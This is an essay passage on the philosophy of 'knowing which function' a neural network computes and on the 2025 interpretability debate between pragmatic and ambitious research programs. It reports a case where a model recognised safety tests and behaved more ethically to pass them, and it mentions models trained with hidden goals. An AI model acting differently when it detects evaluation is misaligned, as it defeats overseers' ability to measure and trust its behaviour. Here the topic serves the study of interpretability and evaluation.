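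David Braun rejects the view that the standard depends on purpose in *Now You Know Who Hong Oak Yun Is* (2006). He holds that knowing who someone is only requires knowing an answer to the question of who they are. Even a rather uninformative answer can count, so the standard is very low, and it is the same in every context. On his view, the food blogger's purpose affects which answers are worth giving, but Mary knows where to find coffee either way.

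In the MD5 puzzle, "It is the function that this list of weights computes" is a true answer to the question of which function the network computes. By Braun's standard, Alex therefore knew which function it was as soon as he had the weights, and everything he found later just gave him more answers. On Boër and Lycan's view, the list of weights is enough for someone who wants to run an exact copy. Knowing that the network computes MD5 for strings of up to 32 characters is enough for someone who wants to predict the 16-byte value with an ordinary program. Neither is enough for someone who wants the two secret words.

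Braun's view has trouble with sentences that contain a knowledge claim as a part, such as "If Alex knows which function the network computes, he can predict its values without running it." This sounds true, but on Braun's view it was false on the first evening, because Alex had the weights but couldn't predict anything. The speaker isn't claiming that Alex knows, so it is hard to see how the purpose could affect only what is worth claiming. Kindermann (2019) uses conditionals and other such sentences to raise this kind of objection against similar theories of "knows that". Braun could reply that the sentence is false and only seems true because we have a useful kind of answer in mind. People who say that nobody knows what a network computes also have a useful kind of answer in mind, so even if Braun is right about the word "knows", we still have to ask which answers are useful for which purposes.

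The purpose of a question can affect the form its answer has to take. In *Knowing who*, Aloni and Jacinto describe a game in which two aces lie face down in front of John. He wins 10 euros if he picks the ace of spades and loses 10 if he picks the ace of hearts. John knows which card wins if we are asking whether he knows the rules, but not if we are asking whether he will win. Aloni and Jacinto explain this by distinguishing two ways of identifying the cards, by suit and by position, each of which picks out every card exactly once. Functions can also be identified in several such ways, including by published name, by table of values and by list of weights. On the first evening, Alex could identify the function by its weights but not by its name, much as John can identify the winning card by its suit but not by its position.

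A purpose can also affect how much evidence someone needs. Brogaard discusses the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer's example of George W. Bush appearing on television. It is easy to tell whether the person on the screen is Bush or the singer Janet Jackson, but much harder to tell whether it is Bush or Will Ferrell, who impersonates him. Schaffer concludes that what a person knows includes the question it answers. Brogaard replies that mentioning the impersonator raises the standard for knowing that it is Bush at all, so both questions become harder to answer. On either account, the evidence has to rule out the alternatives that matter. Alex could tell from a few test strings that the function was MD5 and not another common hash, but not whether it was MD5 or MD5 with a fault in how it stores the length.

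The purpose of the knowledge affects both usability and warrant. Usability depends on the form of the answer, and warrant depends on which alternatives the evidence has to rule out. Someone may need a very usable description but only weak evidence for it, or may need strong evidence but be able to work with an awkward description.

False beliefs may matter as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the philosopher Benjamin George in which Janna and Rupert both know that a shop called Newstopia sells Italian newspapers, but Rupert also wrongly believes that PaperWorld sells them. George argues that Janna knows where to buy an Italian newspaper and Rupert does not, even though both know the same true answer. Later experiments on how people use such sentences support him. Alex was in a position like Rupert's before he found the flaw with long strings.

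### Useful descriptions and faithful ones

Researchers who study networks have a similar disagreement. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network by what that understanding lets people do, such as predict the network's behavior or reach other practical goals. Its coauthors include Casper, who set the two labeling puzzles, and Heimersheim, who helped to solve them. The philosopher Carlos Zednik, in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021), ties explanation to the questions that different people ask. A person refused a loan may want to know which facts about her led to the refusal, while the developer may want to know which part of the network to repair. An explanation that answers one question may not help with the other.

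Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the network instead. They argue that a network that generalizes has picked up regularities from its training data, and that its internal computations are an implicit explanation of its outputs. Researchers can try to extract this explanation, and whether they succeed is an objective matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful, over a given distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the network's own.

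The two approaches conflict over Casper's second network. His labeling program predicts the network's outputs better than the two-filter account does, so it provides more understanding if understanding means being able to predict. The program is a poor explanation by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, however well it predicts, because the network does not compute the program's intermediate steps.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard states the condition of mechanism well, but someone still has to decide which inputs to cover and how close a match is close enough. A complete copy of the network would match every intermediate value and explain nothing, so they also want an explanation to be shorter than the data it accounts for. They add that even this isn't sufficient, because a zip file need not be any easier to understand than the original. A good explanation has to help someone understand, so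 its quality depends partly on who is using it. They also argue that each network has a single ideal explanation. The thousands of readings that Méloux and colleagues found for one small XOR network count against that, unless there is a principled way to say which one is ideal.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that their whole approach relies on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that generalizing networks learn. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. If it is false, a faithful explanation may exist that nobody can use.

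### The debate of December 2025

In December 2025 this disagreement became a dispute about what researchers should work on. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team would instead work on practical problems in AI safety and measure progress by "proxy tasks", objective tests on current models that stand in for the real goal. Neel Nanda, who leads the team and had reverse-engineered the network for addition mod 113, explained the decision in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In an interview earlier that year, Robert Wiblin had reported Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

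Part of the team's evidence came from spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of learned features. The team could measure and improve how closely the rewritten activations matched the originals, but it didn't know what the remaining error meant, or how small the error had to be before the features were useful. Proxy tasks were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built from a few learned features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, and this was mostly false. The features were better for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as whether a model has a representation of the people and places it knows facts about.

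The Google DeepMind team's main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful behavior, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations associated with recognizing a test and subtracted it while the model ran (a technique called steering). The rate rose to about 8%. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and learned features did no better. The team concludes that Anthropic's researchers did not need to understand much of the model.

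This is good evidence that the 0% was misleading. It is weaker evidence for the 8%, because the researchers measured that rate in a model they had altered. Google DeepMind says a core difficulty in such work is checking that the change in behavior isn't just a side effect of the intervention.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, whose team trained the models with few connections, replied with a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He gave two reasons to aim for complete understanding. First, researchers often can't tell from outputs alone which hypothesis is right, for example about whether a model is secretly working against its users. He compared testing outputs to finding a bug by having a program print messages as it runs, where each message gives only a little information. A debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the program itself, can show all at once that several assumptions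 were wrong. Second, future models will probably be very different, and people who know why a safety method works have a better idea of when it will stop working.

Gao also argued that ambitious work has good tests, such as simulating activations from descriptions and ablating everything outside a proposed circuit. He admitted that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, but he saw this as room for progress. In 2022, researchers published an explanation of how a model chooses between two names that involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. His own team explained behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao noted that the comparison is not entirely fair because his team had trained new models to be easy to read.

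The first commenter on Gao's essay asked what complete understanding would enable anyone to do. No person could hold every detail of a large model in mind. Someone who wanted only to answer particular questions, given plenty of time, would still need all the detail to be certain of even one answer, because they would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model makes it wrong. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than other methods do, the commenter saw little reason to call it "ambitious". Another commenter, a mathematician, wondered whether every small region of the data might have its own explanation, with no single explanation for all of them.

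Google DeepMind's announcement drew objections from the other direction. One reader argued in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Others answered that most progress comes from small practical steps. In 2026 *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argued that the new approach fails by its own standard, because methods that examine a model's internals require more resources than methods that don't, yet must compete with them on the same tasks. The work that survives is then whatever raised the score, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The essay advised researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

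The two programs overlap more than their names suggest. Google DeepMind does not want ambitious work to stop, and some of its proxy tasks test understanding. In one, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. The two programs disagree mainly over the standard. Google DeepMind wants to judge all interpretability work by its results on tasks, while Gao also counts a closer match between the description and the network as progress in itself. Google DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders supports its side on one point. A description can count as exact with a stated error, but nobody can say how large that error may be without knowing what the description is for. However, the success with Sonnet 4.5 shows only that partial understanding is enough for some tasks, and Gao's argument is about other tasks.

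### What four uses require

Sharkey and colleagues discuss monitoring, controlling and predicting AI systems, and learning about the world from them. The table lists four such uses and the standard each requires for the four conditions.

| Use | Exactness | Usability | Mechanism | Warrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting ordinary behavior | A small error rate on typical inputs | The description must be easier to apply than running the network | Not needed while inputs stay typical | Random tests |
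| Ruling out a rare harmful output | No exceptions on any possible input, but for one property only | It must settle that one question | Needed if nobody can search all the inputs | A proof or a calculated limit |
| Editing the network | Close agreement wherever the edit has an effect | It must show what to change | Needed for the parts involved, unless one can test every effect | Tests after the edit |
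| Learning a scientific rule | Agreement with the world matters more than agreement with the network | A person must be able to state and apply the rule | Helpful for finding the rule | New observations of the world |

Suppose a company uses a network to sort customers' emails, and describes it as "putting each email where our staff would put it". The staff can apply this description without running the network. If they check 300 randomly chosen emails and the network agrees with them on every one, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the description is wrong less than 1% of the time. The company doesn't need to know anything about the mechanism until it launches a new product and the emails change. The old tests then no longer cover the inputs, and knowing which words the network relies on could help the company guess where the network will go wrong.

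Rare harmful outputs are harder to rule out by testing. If people use a model ten million times a day and one use in a million leads to serious harm, serious harm occurs about ten times a day. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million would take about three million random tests without a failure. Even then, the bound would not apply to people who search for harmful prompts, since they do not choose prompts at random. It would also fail for a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test, as Sonnet 4.5 did.

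The description can be very incomplete, however. Katz and colleagues could prove their result about an aircraft network's advice "clear of conflict" without describing its other advice or explaining how it works, because a program could search all the cases. Nobody has a search like that for a large language model, so an argument would have to use the model's structure and deal with the hidden parts that Gao's commenter worried about. A mechanistic estimate could show that a harmful output is very unlikely, which may be enough for some purposes, but it would not rule the output out. The property is also harder to state, because "clear of conflict" is one of a few possible outputs, whereas nobody has an exact rule for which texts are harmful.

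Editing a network can require little understanding of it. Suppose someone wants to turn the small XOR network, A − 2B, into one that computes OR, which is 1 when at least one bit is 1. Only the output at (1, 1) has to change, from 0 to 1. The editor could subtract B once instead of twice, which gives 2 − 1 = 1, or keep the output weights and change B from ReLU(x + y − 1) to ReLU(x + y − 1.5), which gives 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. Neither edit changes the outputs for the other three pairs of bits, and a person could find either by trial and error without knowing what A and B represent. But at (3, 0) the first edited network returns 1 and the second returns 0. If inputs like that can occur, testing the four pairs is not enough, and the editor needs to know how A and B behave on other inputs.

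The same is true of steering a language model. The researchers who steered Sonnet 4.5 could measure the effect they wanted without knowing how the model recognized tests, but they had no complete list of side effects to check. Understanding a mechanism can also help people design the next network. The linguist Christopher Potts points out in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the discovery of induction heads, the attention heads behind the two-step copying procedure, led to better models of another type. To design those models, the researchers needed a clear account of one mechanism but not a complete description of any model's function.

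Learning a scientific rule can even require a description that departs from the network. Imagine a ReLU network trained on measurements of pendulums up to 2 meters long, which takes the length and returns the time of one full swing. The physical law for small swings is

T = 2π √(L/g)

where L is the length in meters and g is about 9.81. The network can only approximate this curve with straight pieces. A list of the pieces would be an exact and fairly readable description of the network, but it would be misleading about pendulums. Beyond the last bend, the network's output continues in a straight line. If that line follows the slope of the curve at 2 meters, the network gives 8.5 seconds for a 10-meter pendulum, while the law gives 6.3. A physicist who noticed that the pieces lie close to a square-root curve would have learned something valuable, though as a description of the network it would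 be slightly wrong at most lengths and badly wrong at 10 meters.

Evidence for such a rule has to come from real pendulums, because agreement with the network is only evidence of what the network does. The network must also have learned something close to the rule, which Casper's second network had not.

### Whether "know" becomes too cheap

If purpose sets the standard for knowing, the standard may be too easy to meet. Someone who knows only that GPT-J continues text could claim to know which function it computes. Boër and Lycan would have to accept this claim when the purpose is to tell GPT-J apart from an image classifier, because knowing that it continues text is enough for that.

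The alternatives are not obviously better. Braun's standard is the same for everyone, but it is even lower, because any true answer meets it, whatever the purpose. A high fixed standard is too strict. If knowing required all four conditions over the whole domain, with a proof, then ARC would not know which function its 432-parameter network computes, and the designers of the MD5 network would not have known which function theirs computes. We could set a fixed standard in between, but we would need a reason for the choice, and the natural reason would be that this much knowledge is enough for something people want to do.

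Ordinary usage gives little help in choosing a strict standard, because people sometimes credit each other with knowledge on very weak grounds. In *Knowledge by Constraint* (2021), Holguín describes two students who have each memorized an answer sheet bought from a corrupt teaching assistant, then get bad news about the sheets just before the exam. We may say that the student with the right sheet knows the answers, even if that student no longer believes them and has no good reason to. A solver who guessed "MD5" from a list of hash functions might "know" the answer in this sense, but nobody should rely on that kind of knowledge to decide whether a network is safe.

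A purpose also can't make a false description true. It determines which question we ask, and the network's outputs determine whether the answer is right. For example, "it computes MD5" is false for a 40-character input whatever the purpose, although someone who only enters short strings can safely ignore the error.

The danger is that people may establish a claim for one purpose and use it for another. Aloni and Jacinto describe a dispute about whose perspective determines whether a claim is true. On one view it is the speaker's, and on another it is that of whoever assesses the claim later. Suppose a developer tests a model on typical requests and says, "We know how this model behaves", and a regulator later relies on that statement to rule out rare harms. On the first view the statement was true and the regulator misapplied it, while on the second it is false as the regulator assesses it.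 Either way, the regulator has no evidence about rare harms, and would have seen this if the developer had said which inputs the tests covered and what error rate they could detect.
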